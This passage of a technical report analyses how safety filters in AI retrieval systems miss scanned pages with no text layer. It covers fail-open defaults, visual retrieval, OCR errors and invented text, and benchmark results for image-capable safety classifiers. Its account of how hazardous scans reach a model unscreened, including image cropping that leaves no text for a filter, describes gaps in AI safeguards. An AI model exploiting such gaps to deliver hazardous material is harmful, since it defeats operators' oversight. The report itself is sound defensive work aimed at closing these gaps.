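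When only the text is available, van Strien suggests compressing its last 500 bytes, because repetitive text shrinks far more than ordinary prose. This caught 736 of 749 looped pages and wrongly flagged 51 of about 40,000 normal ones. Those figures are optimistic, since van Strien chose the thresholds on the same pages. On a second set of documents, the check caught 392 of 412, and its false alarms were mostly tables. It misses loops that count upwards, because the numbers change at each repetition.

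A transcription can also stop early without looping. On a set of historical newspapers, 190 pages reached the output limit, fewer than half of them because of loops. Most of the others were dense pages with more text than the limit allowed. The filter would get accurate, readable text from the top of such a page and nothing from the bottom, so tests for emptiness or garbled characters would not detect the problem. Raising the limit fixes this, but someone has to notice the missing text first.

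### What a filter can return for empty text

A classifier that a company runs itself will usually score an empty string like any other input unless a developer has written a check. Commercial services vary. Amazon Comprehend, a text-analysis service with a toxicity detector, requires each piece of text to have at least one character, so it rejects an empty string as an invalid request. This error is useful because the application has to handle it. But a stray page number would meet the minimum, and scans often yield only that.

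Other products, such as agentgateway and Model Armor, skip the check in some cases, so the application must not count a skipped check as a pass.

It is safer for the software in front of the classifier to decide, page by page, whether there is enough text to classify. That software can then record one of three outcomes: hazard, no hazard, or not checked, with the reason. The classifier supplies only the first two. An operator can test this with three harmless inputs: an empty string, a string of spaces, and a lone page number taken from a scan. If any input comes back as "no hazard", the log can't be trusted on scans.

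Blank pages need to be handled separately, or they will overwhelm the "not checked" pile. ocrsieve, a tool that sorts pages by the kind of extraction they need, classes blank pages separately from typed and handwritten scans. If the page image is also blank, an empty string is the correct transcription, and the system can let the page through.

### Fail-safe defaults and their precedents

Deciding what to do with the pages left in that pile is an old problem in computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, lists design principles that engineers still use. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion," which means the system refuses access unless it finds a reason to grant it.

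They argue that a fault in a mechanism that grants permission tends to make it refuse access, which people notice quickly because they can't get to their files. If the mechanism instead looks for reasons to refuse, a fault tends to make it allow access, and this may go unnoticed in normal use. A hazard filter is of the second type because it passes a document unless the classifier finds something wrong. The bridge survey fails in this way.

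Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about users and files, where an administrator can say who may open what. Their principle can't be applied literally to documents, because nobody can list every harmless one. But it can be applied to the narrower question of whether the filter has read the page. A system can require a record that the classifier received usable text before it counts a page as passed, so a page that yields only an empty string would not pass.

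The nearest precedent is in email systems, which have dealt with unreadable attachments for decades. In Microsoft's Exchange Online and Purview, which companies use to handle mail and stop private data from leaking, an administrator can write rules for attachments that the service could not scan, did not finish scanning, or found to have a password. The administrator also chooses what happens to the message, such as blocking it or sending it to someone for approval. The label "could not be scanned" is separate from any finding about the contents.

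Those labels may not help with scanned pages, though. The service supports PDFs, and text extraction from an image-only PDF can finish without finding any words, so the attachment could count as scanned. Microsoft sells OCR for Purview as an optional feature, which suggests that the standard scan doesn't read images. A company that relies on the "could not be scanned" rule to catch image-only PDFs should test the rule by sending itself one.

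Defaults differ widely in other mail software. ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, doesn't fully scan files that exceed its size limits, and it reports no virus in them unless an administrator turns on a warning. This default fails open, presumably because large attachments are common and few carry viruses. When an external filter is unavailable, Postfix, a widely used mail server, by default asks the sending server to try again later, so the message is neither delivered nor lost.

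A retrieval system could hold back page images until it has run OCR on them and classified the new text. At the five pages a second that Hugging Face's team reached on one graphics processor, OCR of the bridge survey's thirty-nine scanned pages would take about eight seconds. The user of a research agent that already runs for several minutes would hardly notice this delay. It would be more annoying in a live conversation, and a long scan could take minutes.

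### The case against withholding every unread page

Failing closed withholds every scanned page the filter cannot read, but being a scan is weak evidence that a page is hazardous. No published count gives the true rate, but suppose one scanned page in 10,000 is hazardous. Withholding all of them would then block 9,999 harmless pages for each hazardous one. This makes sense only if letting the hazardous page through would do more harm than losing all the others. That might be true for a service restricted to a sensitive field, but for a general search tool the trade looks bad, as it did in the earlier worked example.

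The policy would also hardly affect people who read this year's news, while historians would lose much of their material. So would materials scientists who consult typewritten reports from the 1950s, because a scan may be the only version of the documents they need.

Saltzer and Schroeder also held that protection must be easy to use, or people won't apply it correctly. Users who keep losing harmless documents will ask for an exemption, switch the filter off or take the file to a service without one. An operator whose filter fails closed on every scan could end up screening fewer pages than one whose filter fails open on a few.

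These objections are much weaker if the operator runs OCR first and withholds only the pages on which it fails. The operator could narrow the policy further by using whatever text the file does have. The title on the bridge survey's cover sheet raises no concern, so the system might release a page from that file even if OCR had failed on it. If the title or the user's question touched a subject the filter screens for, the system could hold the same page for a person to review. Titles are sometimes vague or missing, so this check would help set priorities for review but would not replace reading the page.

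Whatever the rule, the system should report which pages it withheld to both the model and the user. Otherwise failing closed also causes silent failures. For example, if the model receives only the cover sheet, it answers as if it had the whole survey, and the user has no way to know that thirty-nine pages are missing.

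## Experiments on finding and reading page images

A scan that the filter did not read can do harm only if the system finds it and the model can read it. Text-based search can't find a page stored only as an image, but a newer kind of retrieval searches page images. Small models use page images much less well than text, while a stronger model used them slightly better than text.

### Why text search misses scans

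A keyword index records which words occur in which passage. The search software ranks passages by adding up a score for each query word that a passage contains, so a page with no words scores zero on every query.

Other text indexes use an embedding model, which converts a passage into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The search returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Even if the model could convert an empty string, every page without extractable text would get the same vector, so the search couldn't distinguish page 12 of the bridge survey from a blank sheet.

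*Multimodal CoLRAG-TF* (Yasuno, 2026) describes a working system with this problem. The system answers questions about floods, earthquakes and typhoons using 43 Japanese ministry PDFs about events from 1958 to 2025. It copies paragraphs from the text layer and runs OCR only on tables it can't extract directly. In a sample of 38 tables, direct extraction worked for 26 and OCR for another seven, while five yielded nothing. Degraded scans from the 1950s to the 1980s are missing from the index, which Yasuno says leaves "systematic blind spots for historical disaster data." One likely reason is that the system never runs OCR on paragraphs.

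The system's test results don't reveal the missing scans. Yasuno reports that searches found 99 percent of the passages needed for 457 test questions, but a language model had written those questions from passages already in the index. A scan outside the index couldn't give rise to a question, so its absence couldn't lower the score. (The 99 percent is also hard to reconcile with Yasuno's breakdown, which gives 100 percent for 169 simple questions and 50 percent for 288 that combine several passages.)

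This weakness in search accidentally protects an operator whose hazard filter reads only text, but a link or a typed cover sheet can still lead to a scan.

### Searching pictures of pages

Visual retrieval removes that protection. It matches a typed query against page images "with no OCR step in between" (Hugging Face, *Multi-Vector (Late Interaction) Embedding Models with Sentence Transformers*). The approach goes back to ColPali, a model that Manuel Faysse and colleagues released in 2024. ColPali found pages more accurately than OCR-based systems and took less time to prepare them for search. According to *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026), an IBM Research report on a more recent model, layout detection and OCR took about 3.5 seconds a page in the ColPali study, ten times as long as encoding the page image.

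In IBM's version of the method, software renders each page as an image, which the model divides into 576 to 2,880 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The model condenses these into a quarter as many units and processes the units together so that each one reflects its surroundings. It then produces a vector of 128 numbers for each unit, and the index stores these vectors with a reference to the page.

When a user searches, the same model converts each word or word fragment of the query into a vector of the same kind. If the query's vectors are q₁, q₂ and so on, and the page's are d₁, d₂ and so on, the page's score is

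s(q, d) = (1/|q|) · Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

where |q| is the number of query vectors. The software finds the best match on the page for each part of the query and averages the results. Engineers call this late interaction because the software compares the query and the page only at the end.

Suppose a user searches for "bridge foundations" and each word gets one vector. On page 12 of the survey, the best match might score 0.5 for "bridge" and 0.9 for "foundations", an average of 0.7. The cover sheet might score 0.8 and 0.2, an average of 0.5. With these invented numbers, page 12 outranks the cover sheet, which is the only page a text index could have returned.

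The system then passes the best pages to the model as images. No software transcribes the pages, so the user's query is the only text in the process. An operator who wants to screen the results has only images and vectors, which a text classifier cannot process.

Page images used for search don't have to be sharp. IBM's model reads a page at no more than 0.74 megapixels, or about 89 dots per inch for a US letter page, well below the 300 common in office scanning. The system can still give a sharper copy to the model that answers the question.

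Speed and storage are no longer serious obstacles to visual retrieval. IBM's model encodes about 35 pages a second on one data-centre graphics processor, so a million pages take about eight hours. Hugging Face's team processed about five pages a second with OCR, though on different hardware. The vectors for a million pages fill about 140 gigabytes, or 31 if the operator merges similar ones, which preserves 98.8 percent of the search quality. Builders who adopt visual retrieval therefore have less reason to run OCR, and they may have an archive of images and vectors that nobody can check by searching for words.

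### Results against text search

Visual retrieval improved so quickly that its first standard test became too easy. Macé, Loison and Faysse (2025) introduced a harder test in *ViDoRe Benchmark V2*, reporting that the best models scored above 90 percent on the first by March 2025.

*ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026) compared text and visual retrieval on ten collections totalling 26,000 pages, with 3,099 questions in six languages. The text models received text from an extraction tool, and the visual models received page images. The scores below use nDCG, which here runs from 0 to 100 and is highest when the most relevant pages come first.

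| Retrieval method | Searches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25S) | Text | 20.3 |
| Jina-v4 | Text | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Text | 51.0 |
| Jina-v4 with a text reranker | Text | 63.6 |
| ColPali | Page images | 43.1 |
| Jina-v4 | Page images | 57.6 |
| Jina-v4 with a visual reranker | Page images | 57.8 |
| ColEmbed-3B-v2 | Page images | 59.8 |

The fairest comparison is between the two plain Jina-v4 rows, because the same model searched both versions of the documents. It scored seven points higher with images. Keyword search did badly partly because many questions were in a different language from the documents.

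The best result nevertheless came from text search. Adding a reranker, a second model that rescores the pages the first one found, raised the text search score by 13 points but the visual search score by only 0.2. So in January 2026, a builder could reasonably have stayed with text search for documents with good text. Visual reranking may have improved since then. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) describes a reranker that scores text, images or both, and that ranked first on a later version of the benchmark at the end of November.

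These scores understate the advantage of visual retrieval on scans that have no text layer. If nobody runs OCR on such a page, none of the text methods in the table can find it, with or without a reranker.

In specialised books, searching captions can still work better than searching images. Zafeiriou, Koulouris and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Structure-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Under Data Scarcity, Privacy Constraints and Out-of-Domain Content*, searched for figures in 29 atlases of forensic pathology, dentistry and geology. Searching the captions scored 0.76 to 0.87 on a 0-to-1 version of the measure, while the best model that matched queries to the figures scored 0.27 to 0.54. The image-matching models had been trained mostly on other kinds of picture, and the searches were for individual figures rather than whole pages. Zafeiriou and colleagues ran OCR on pages without a usable text layer,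 so a system built the same way would also have text to give a filter.

### New models and existing indexes

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released two visual retrieval models in October 2026, pplx-embed-v2-late-0.6b and pplx-embed-v2-late-9b. The company's listing, *pplx-embed-v2*, describes the series as "text embedding models," which could mislead an operator checking which parts of a system handle images.

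*Perplexity 开源多模态嵌入模型 pplx-embed-v2-late* (roughly, "Perplexity open-sources the multimodal embedding model pplx-embed-v2-late"; 杨, 2026) reports that the models encode pages as images and can search PDFs, slides and scans without OCR. One index can hold text, pictures and rendered PDF pages. A company can build the index with the large model and search it with the small one, even on a user's device. That combination scored 63.5 on the ViDoRe V3 image test, compared with 62.3 when the small model did both.

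IBM's comparison supports the claim that Perplexity's small model is strong. Perplexity's model averaged 0.753 over eight benchmarks and IBM's own model averaged 0.721, though IBM's was twice as fast. On ViDoRe V3 alone, IBM lists Perplexity's model at 61.4. According to *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), the second-best model on that leaderboard in February scored 61.6 with 8 billion parameters, about thirteen times as many as Perplexity's. The two ViDoRe scores are averages over slightly different sets of documents, but search of this quality now runs on much smaller computers.

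When Perplexity released the models, users had to run them on their own hardware, and a hosted version was still to come. The release doesn't show whether Perplexity's search engine uses them.

Two of the newer designs make it easy to add scans to an existing text index. Oldridge describes models that gained the ability to encode page images while keeping their text vectors unchanged, so an operator doesn't have to rebuild the index. Queries encoded by IBM's new model can also search an index built by IBM's earlier text model. A company could add page images of its old scans to its existing index and start finding them the same day. If its hazard filter still classifies only extracted text, the search upgrade opens a gap in the filter's coverage, even though nobody has changed the filter or the answering model.

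### Pages that a model finds but doesn't use

Once a system has found the right page, the model still has to get the answer from it. In *Found but Not Read*, Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) separated these two steps. They wrote 2,346 questions about 1,173 born-digital documents. Half the questions needed one passage, and half needed passages from two different pages.

A visual retriever chose 16 pages for each question, and these included every page needed for the answer on all but two questions. Retrieval was easier because each document had only 16 to 24 pages. The high success rate suited the experiment because it meant that nearly every wrong answer came from misreading the pages, not from failing to find them.

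Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, answered each question from the sixteen page images alone and again with text added. The added text was the sixteen passages from those pages whose words best matched the question. The model answered 35.0 percent of the one-passage questions correctly with images alone, 50.6 percent with OCR text added, and 69.1 percent with the exact text layer added. On the two-passage questions, OCR text raised accuracy from 15.3 to 28.7 percent, and the exact text layer again raised it about twice as much.

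OCR text helped less because it was less faithful. On average, the best OCR passage contained 76 percent of the words and word fragments in the evidence, and it was nearly complete for only about half the items.

Text also helped larger models. Xia and colleagues gave the exact text layer to six models from three families, and all six improved on both kinds of question. The four Qwen models gained 19 to 36 points. The other two gained 29 to 61, but they received coarser images so that sixteen pages would fit, which probably exaggerated the benefit of text. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the gain on one-passage questions fell from 36 points for the model with 2 billion parameters to 23 for the one with 8 billion. The gain of 13 to 16 points from OCR text was measured only on the smallest model, so larger models might gain less.

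Xia and colleagues ran a further test to find out why the model had failed. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when they added different things to the same page images.

| Added to the page images | One-passage questions | Two-passage questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best-matching OCR passages | +16.5 | +14.1 |
| All OCR text from the sixteen pages | +22.1 | +17.9 |
| The same passages as cropped pictures, without text | +15.2 | +12.3 |
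| Red boxes around the same passages | −3.0 | +0.5 |

The cropped pictures contained nothing that wasn't on the full pages, yet they provided about nine-tenths of the benefit of the OCR passages. The model could evidently read the words but couldn't find them among sixteen dense pages, and boxes didn't help it locate them.

The benefit of OCR text depended on finding the right pages. When Xia and colleagues replaced the pages containing the answer with other pages from the same document, the gain from OCR text fell from 14.9 to 4.3 points on one-passage questions. Text from an unrelated document made no detectable difference, so the improvement came from the content of the text.

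On MMLongBench-Doc, an existing set of questions about long documents, adding extracted text raised accuracy by 8.5 points when the evidence was text but lowered it by 4.6 points when the evidence was a chart or figure. The overall gain was only 0.4 points because charts and figures were more common in the set. A transcript of a chart may list its labels and numbers without showing which belongs to which, so the model can do worse relying on the transcript than looking at the picture.

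### Stronger readers

Loison and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, and got a different result. They counted a question as hard if none of six language models could answer it without documents. When they gave Gemini the correct pages for the hard questions, it answered 64.7 percent correctly from images and 62.3 percent from text. When a visual retriever chose the pages, Gemini scored 54.5 percent from images and 51.7 percent from text.

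The two experiments don't contradict each other. Xia and colleagues added text to images and asked about written passages, whereas Loison and colleagues used one in place of the other and asked about documents full of tables and charts. The models also differed greatly in ability. Gemini scored 63.4 percent on the hard questions when given the correct pages as both text and images, slightly below its score with images alone.

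The hard questions matter most for a hazard filter because they cover knowledge the models didn't already have. Gemini could get that knowledge from page images at least as well as from extracted text. An operator running a strong model shouldn't assume that sending a page as an image makes its contents much harder for the model to use.

### How much weaker reading reduces the exposure

A small model could get substantially less from page images than from text. Qwen3-VL-2B answered about half as many one-passage questions from images alone as it did with the exact text layer. In the earlier worked example, 300 hazardous scans passed the filter unread, along with 35 typed pages that the filter had misjudged. If each scan were half as useful to the model as a typed page, the 300 scans would be equivalent to about 150 typed pages, which is still most of the hazardous material the model could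 use.

A discount of half is probably too large in many real cases. Xia and colleagues gave the model sixteen pages at once, and a two-page scan would give it much less to search. The discount should also be smaller for better models, as it was within the Qwen3-VL family.

An agent might also recover much of the lost accuracy by cropping a page image to the relevant part, which creates no text for a filter to check. The evidence for this is indirect, because Xia and colleagues used OCR text to decide what to crop. Visual retrieval may be able to choose the region instead. Wang (2026), in *Contextual Embeddings Beyond the Gold Chunk*, reports that a related family of Perplexity models retrieves better when software divides page images into smaller pieces. Passing those pieces to the answering model would partly solve the problem of where to look. This combination would be worth testing because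 it could make scans easier to find and read.

### Old, damaged and handwritten pages

Neither reading experiment used the kind of scan that most often lacks a text layer. Xia and colleagues used only born-digital documents, whose rendered pages have clean type and straight lines. Loison and colleagues say their collections don't represent scanned handwritten notes. Faded type, stains and handwriting could lower a model's accuracy below the figures above.

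Tests give only a rough idea of how well transcription works on old print. Van Strien's test on old natural history books and journals counted repetition loops but didn't measure how accurately the models read the pages. In Yasuno's system, older OCR failed outright on five of 38 tables, but that sample is too small to give a reliable failure rate, and a modern vision-capable model might have read the tables that failed.

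An operator can get a more useful answer by testing the archive at hand. The operator could choose harmless scans from several decades, have a person write questions about them, and compare the model's answers from the page images with its answers from a careful human transcription. The difference would show how much the condition of the pages protects against misuse in that archive and how much it hinders ordinary users.

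### The cost of giving a model only text

An operator could close the gap by withholding page images and giving the model the same extracted text as the filter. In Loison and colleagues' test with the correct pages, using text instead of images lowered Gemini's score by 2.4 points on hard questions and 2.0 points overall. That loss may seem small if the filter then receives everything the model does.

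The gap between images and text varied widely by subject. Gemini scored nearly six points higher with images than with text on computer science documents and nearly five points higher on pharmaceutical ones, but about one point lower on human resources documents. Using text instead of images would probably lose the most where the answer is in a drawing, chart or diagram. In the bridge survey, a cross-section of the foundations could contain measurements that the written pages don't repeat, and OCR would return only its labels.

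Those documents also had usable text to extract, whereas everything on an image-only page would be lost without OCR. An operator who serves engineers or scientists may therefore decide to keep the page images, and the filter would then need to be able to screen them.

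## Tests of filters that read OCR text or page images

An operator who keeps sending page images to the model can screen them by running OCR and passing the text to the text filter, or by using a classifier that accepts images. No published test appears to measure how many hazardous scanned pages either method catches. The closest evidence comes from tests of classifiers that sort scans by document type or abstracts by topic, and from tests of safety classifiers on photographs and memes.

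### How OCR errors change classification

The largest relevant experiment used RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. The pages date from roughly the 1950s to 2006 and belong to sixteen types, such as letter, invoice and scientific report. They have no text layer, so classifying their text requires OCR. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, ran every page through Tesseract 4.1.1, a free OCR program, and Textract, a commercial OCR service from Amazon. They then trained the same classifiers on each program's transcriptions and tested them on other pages.

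About a tenth of the collection's labels were wrong. The table shows accuracy after Larson and Leach corrected those labels or removed the pages.

| Classifier | With Tesseract text | With Textract text |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier based on word frequencies | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| BERT, a small language model | 90.2% | 96.0% |
| RoBERTa, a variant of BERT | 90.4% | 96.0% |
| LayoutLM, which also uses the position of each word | 92.4% | 97.0% |

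BERT misclassified 4.0 percent of pages with Textract and 9.8 percent with Tesseract, more than twice as many. But even the worst combination was right on 86 percent of pages, whereas an empty string gives a classifier nothing to base a prediction on. In the earlier worked example, a filter without OCR missed all 300 hazardous scans. If the choice of OCR program changed a hazard filter's recall as much as it changed BERT's accuracy, it would affect about 17 of those scans. Turning on OCR should therefore improve recall much more than choosing the best program.

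Document type is probably easier to recognise than a hazard. The word "invoice" at the top of a page may be enough to identify the type, but a dangerous passage could be a single paragraph near the bottom. The classifiers also had an advantage over a hazard filter trained on typed documents, because their training and test text came from the same OCR program and they could learn its typical errors.

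Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained a simple word-frequency classifier on clean text to sort the titles and abstracts of COVID-19 papers into prevention, treatment and epidemiology. They then randomly replaced, deleted and inserted characters to imitate OCR errors. Across 10,000 examples, the average F1 score fell only from 0.773 to 0.765, and a conservative spelling corrector recovered about four-fifths of the loss. On 103 abstracts with real extraction errors, correcting the text made no clear difference to the results of BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers.

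The artificial damage was mild and affected long words less often than short ones. The chance of an error in a word of n letters was 0.15/√n, which is 7.5 percent for four letters and under 4 percent for sixteen. Real OCR probably has the opposite pattern, since a long word has more letters to misread. If each letter had an independent 1 percent chance of error, OCR would damage about 4 percent of four-letter words and 15 percent of sixteen-letter ones. Hazard filters may rely on long technical names, so real OCR would probably cause a larger loss than the small one in this test.

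The test of toxicity classifiers most relevant to OCR text used speech transcripts. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) compared the classifiers' results on automatic transcripts and on transcripts that people had corrected. Correction improved overall performance only slightly. This is only weak evidence about OCR text, because speech recognition tends to replace one real word with another, while OCR often produces strings that aren't words.

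Better OCR also can't make up for a poor classifier. *WebPII* (2026) tested ways of finding personal data in screenshots. A rule-based detector scored between 0.176 and 0.183 out of 1, whichever OCR program supplied the text.

*From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) tested how well language models extract labelled values, such as dates and amounts, from OCR text. In many of the tests, OCR errors harmed the extraction of exact values more than the identification of fields. A filter that only has to recognise a dangerous subject should therefore work fairly well on OCR text. A filter that has to distinguish a general account from usable instructions may do worse, because the difference can be a few quantities.

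### OCR accuracy on clean and difficult pages

Current OCR models do very well on the standard test, OmniDocBench v1.6. According to the *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), the test contains 1,651 PDF pages from ten types of document. The overall score is the average of the scores for text, formulas and tables. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists TeleOCR at 96.91 out of 100 as of October. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) reports 96.83 for Xiaomi's own system, and the *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) reports 96.74 for OvisOCR3. These differences are too small to matter to a hazard filter.

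The text score is more relevant to a filter than the overall score. It is based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn the transcription into the correct text (the edit distance), divided by the length of the text. TeleOCR's text score of 97.33 corresponds to about 2.7 changes per 100 characters.

Accuracy falls sharply on Wild-OmniDocBench, a companion test with pages captured in rougher conditions. Transcripts from GLM-OCR, a model with 0.9 billion parameters, needed about 4.4 changes per 100 characters on the standard test and 15.1 on the rougher one. For dots.ocr, a larger model, the figure rose from 4.8 to 14.8. The best models on the standard test might do better on the rougher one, but a score of 97 on the standard test is a poor guide to how well a model will transcribe a bad scan.

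An edit distance of 15 percent can also result from different kinds of failure. A classifier may still recognise the subject of a page if OCR gets one letter in seven wrong throughout, because some words are undamaged, but it cannot catch a passage in the last seventh of a page if OCR drops that part and transcribes the rest perfectly. An operator choosing an OCR program for a filter should therefore count missing passages separately from misspelled words.

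Another test, olmOCR-Bench, has eight categories, including one for old scans and one for old scans of mathematics. A good overall score can therefore hide a bad result on old print. For example, a system that scored 90 on seven categories and 50 on old scans would average 85. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) leads with an average of three categories: tables, mathematics from recent papers, and mathematics from old scans. That average suits a model trained mainly on tables and formulas, but it leaves out ordinary old text, the category closest to the bridge survey. An operator should look for the old-scans score itself.

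### Why OCR can invent text

Tesseract recognises the shapes of characters and words. When it fails, it usually produces garbled text or nothing. A vision-capable model generates a transcription piece by piece, using both the image and learned patterns of what text usually comes next. If the image is unclear, those patterns can outweigh the image, and the model may produce a fluent sentence that is not on the page.

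In *Reading in the Dark with Foveated Event Vision* (2025), a version of ChatGPT transcribed news articles and other coherent text more accurately than Google's dedicated OCR service. It did worse on random words and letters, where context didn't help it predict the text. Part numbers, measurements and rare chemical names are also hard to predict from context, so the advantage may be smaller for technical documents than for ordinary prose.

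*RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes a small question-answering project for support staff at the Romanian government agency that finances rural investments. The documents had to stay inside the agency, so everything ran on a laptop. Some were scans, including workflow diagrams and a ministerial order, and Mușetoiu first tried to transcribe them with gemma3:4b, a vision-capable model with 4 billion parameters. The model produced plausible flowchart content that was not in the image. Tesseract returned the diagrams' real labels, though not in a useful order. The project switched to Tesseract and added a note to each transcription stating its origin and limitations.

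This test used one small, general-purpose model on a few documents, and Mușetoiu gives no error rate. But *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (2025) found that on 60 poor-quality images of ultrasound reports, such models made fewer errors than conventional OCR and got more than 92 percent of the numbers right. Blur and shadow badly affected Tesseract. An operator might therefore prefer a vision-capable model for blurred prose and Tesseract for diagrams, and test both on the archive itself.

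Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025) found in *olmOCR* that models given only a page image tended to complete unfinished sentences, or to invent longer passages when the image was ambiguous. Adding text and positions from the PDF file greatly reduced this. But an image-only page has no text to add, so this fix is unavailable for the pages where a hazard filter most needs OCR.

The software around the OCR model can also leave scanned pages unread. If a page fails repeatedly, olmOCR falls back to extracting the text layer. This is sensible for a born-digital page, but for a scan it would return an empty string. An operator who uses olmOCR for a filter should record each fallback and treat those pages as unread.

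Invented OCR text is worse for a filter than garbled text, because a check for strange characters won't flag a fluent paragraph that has replaced a hazardous passage.

### When the filter and the model read a page differently

If the filter receives OCR text and the model receives the page image, the OCR engine and the model read the page independently. Larson and Leach's comparison of Tesseract and Textract gives some idea of how far two readings can differ. The overlap scores below run from 0 to 100 percent and ignore word order.

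| Type of page | Typical overlap in words | No text from Tesseract | No text from Textract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 87% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Scientific report | 80% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Scientific publication | 71% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Specification | 68% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Handwritten page | 9% | 10.7% | 1.6% |

The two readings of typed letters are similar enough that a filter would probably give the same result for both, but the two readings of handwritten pages have little in common. The figures don't show which program was right, and newer OCR models may agree more often.

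If OCR drops or replaces a passage that the model can read, a filter that relies on the OCR text still can't check that passage. Inventing a dangerous-sounding phrase is a less serious error, because the system then withholds a harmless page, and a person can find the mistake by looking at the scan.

An operator can transcribe a page again with a second OCR program and treat large differences between the two transcripts as a warning. The system could then send the page to a classifier that accepts images or to a person. A single threshold for all pages would work badly, because one that suited typed letters would flag almost all handwriting.

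A second OCR program is also useful when the first finds no text, because one empty result is weak evidence that a page is blank. Textract found no text on 15,979 pages and Tesseract found none on 13,833, but only 4,253 pages were empty for both. Most of the disagreement came from file folders, which have few words, and some of the extra text may have been stray marks that a program mistook for letters.

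### Classifiers that accept page images

A classifier that works on the page image doesn't depend on a transcription, but some image classifiers learn the appearance of a type of document instead of its content. Larson and Leach found that image-only classifiers lost 14 to 28 percentage points of accuracy on documents from other sources, while text classifiers lost 3 to 4. The image classifiers had partly learned the appearance of one archive, including the identification codes that lawyers had stamped on its pages. A hazard filter trained the same way might flag pages because of a typewriter font or a particular agency's letterhead.

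More capable models do better. Larson and Leach also tested Jev 1.13, a commercial classifier that chooses among a given set of labels and was not trained on this collection. With corrected labels, it identified the document type on 78.5 percent of pages from the image and 72.3 percent from Textract text. Fehlis, Bengfort and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing Document AI* that Claude Sonnet identified the type of a page from its image with 98 percent accuracy in a system for processing forms. A simpler method, which compared each image with labelled examples, reached 92 percent. These results show that a model can classify whole scanned pages well from images alone, but layout reveals much more about a document's type than about whether its contents are dangerous.

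Some safety classifiers accept images. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and accepts text alone or text with images, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) compares about ten classifiers that accept images with text-only ones, which receive only the text that accompanies an image. On a scan with no accompanying text, a text-only classifier would be in the same position as the filter in the bridge example.

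The most relevant test gives a safety classifier nothing but the picture, which is also how a retrieved scan may arrive. *SingGuard* (2026) reports results on six sets of images:

- pornography
- weapons
- violence
- crime scenes
- a general collection of unsafe pictures
- Hateful Memes, a set released by Facebook

Some well-known classifiers did very badly. Llama Guard 3 Vision, an earlier Meta model, had an F1 of 0.0025 on weapons and 0.19 on violence, and Llama Guard 4 scored well below 0.7 on most of the sets. A classifier that takes images as input can therefore still miss nearly all the harmful ones when they come without a conversation.

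Of the six sets, Hateful Memes is the closest to pictures of text. A meme usually combines a photograph with a short caption, and the classifier often has to understand both to recognise an insult. GuardReasoner-VL had the best F1, 0.87, which shows some ability to use words inside a picture. However, a ten-word caption in large letters is much easier to read than a 500-word page in small type. None of the six sets consists of document pages or covers hazardous technical knowledge.

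Newer tests cover more kinds of harm but still omit much of this subject. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tests safety classifiers on text, images, audio and video, using ten categories of harm. One category is cybersecurity, but no category is named for chemical, biological or nuclear hazards. A classifier might put a dangerous laboratory procedure under "physical harm" or "illegal activity", but a good average score across the ten categories wouldn't show that it does.

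Current evidence is stronger for OCR followed by a text classifier than for an image classifier. Text classifiers lost much less performance when moved to a different document collection, and operators can inspect the text the classifier received. An image classifier is worth adding for diagrams and for pages where OCR fails, provided someone first tests it on full pages of print.

### Seconds and dollars per page

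Hugging Face timed several extraction tools on 1,519 pages from 250 documents and separately measured OCR speed on an H100 graphics processor. Fehlis and colleagues timed OCR and image classification in their forms system. The table applies these speeds to a 50-page scan.

| Method | Seconds per page | Seconds for 50 pages | Result on a scan with no text layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| pypdfium2, the fastest parser | 0.0043 | 0.2 | No text |
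| pypdf, another parser | 0.058 | 3 | No text |
| Docling's layout model | 1.4 to 2.5 | 70 to 125 | No text unless OCR is on |
| RolmOCR on one H100 | 0.19 | 10 | A transcription |
| docTR, an older OCR program, on a graphics processor | 1 to 2 | 50 to 100 | A transcription |
| Claude Sonnet classifying each page image | 2 to 3 | 100 to 150 | A label |

The last two rows assume that the system processes one page at a time, though it could send several at once if it had enough capacity. Without a graphics processor, docTR is three to five times slower, so the 50-page scan could take from two and a half to more than eight minutes.

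OCR on one H100 would therefore add about ten seconds to the wait for a user who asks about a 50-page scan. This assumes that the processor is free and handles many pages together, as in Hugging Face's measurement. On a busy service the wait could be much longer, because requests queue once the processors reach capacity. Fehlis and colleagues saw this queueing in their system, where OCR took about two-thirds of the processing time for a typical eight-page document.

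Speed also depends on catching failures early. Hugging Face's OCR model processed 4.1 pages a second until the team added a check that stopped it from repeating the same text. The rate then rose to 5.2 pages a second. A filter needs that check anyway, so the change improved both screening and speed.

Reading a single scan costs little. Poznanski and colleagues estimated in 2025 that olmOCR could convert a million pages to text for $190, or about one cent for a 50-page scan. GPT-4o cost $12,480 for the same job, or half that for work that could wait. Fehlis and colleagues paid about one cent a page to classify page images with Claude, which comes to 50 cents for a 50-page scan. That could become expensive for a service that opens thousands of scans a day, though prices for a given quality have been falling quickly.

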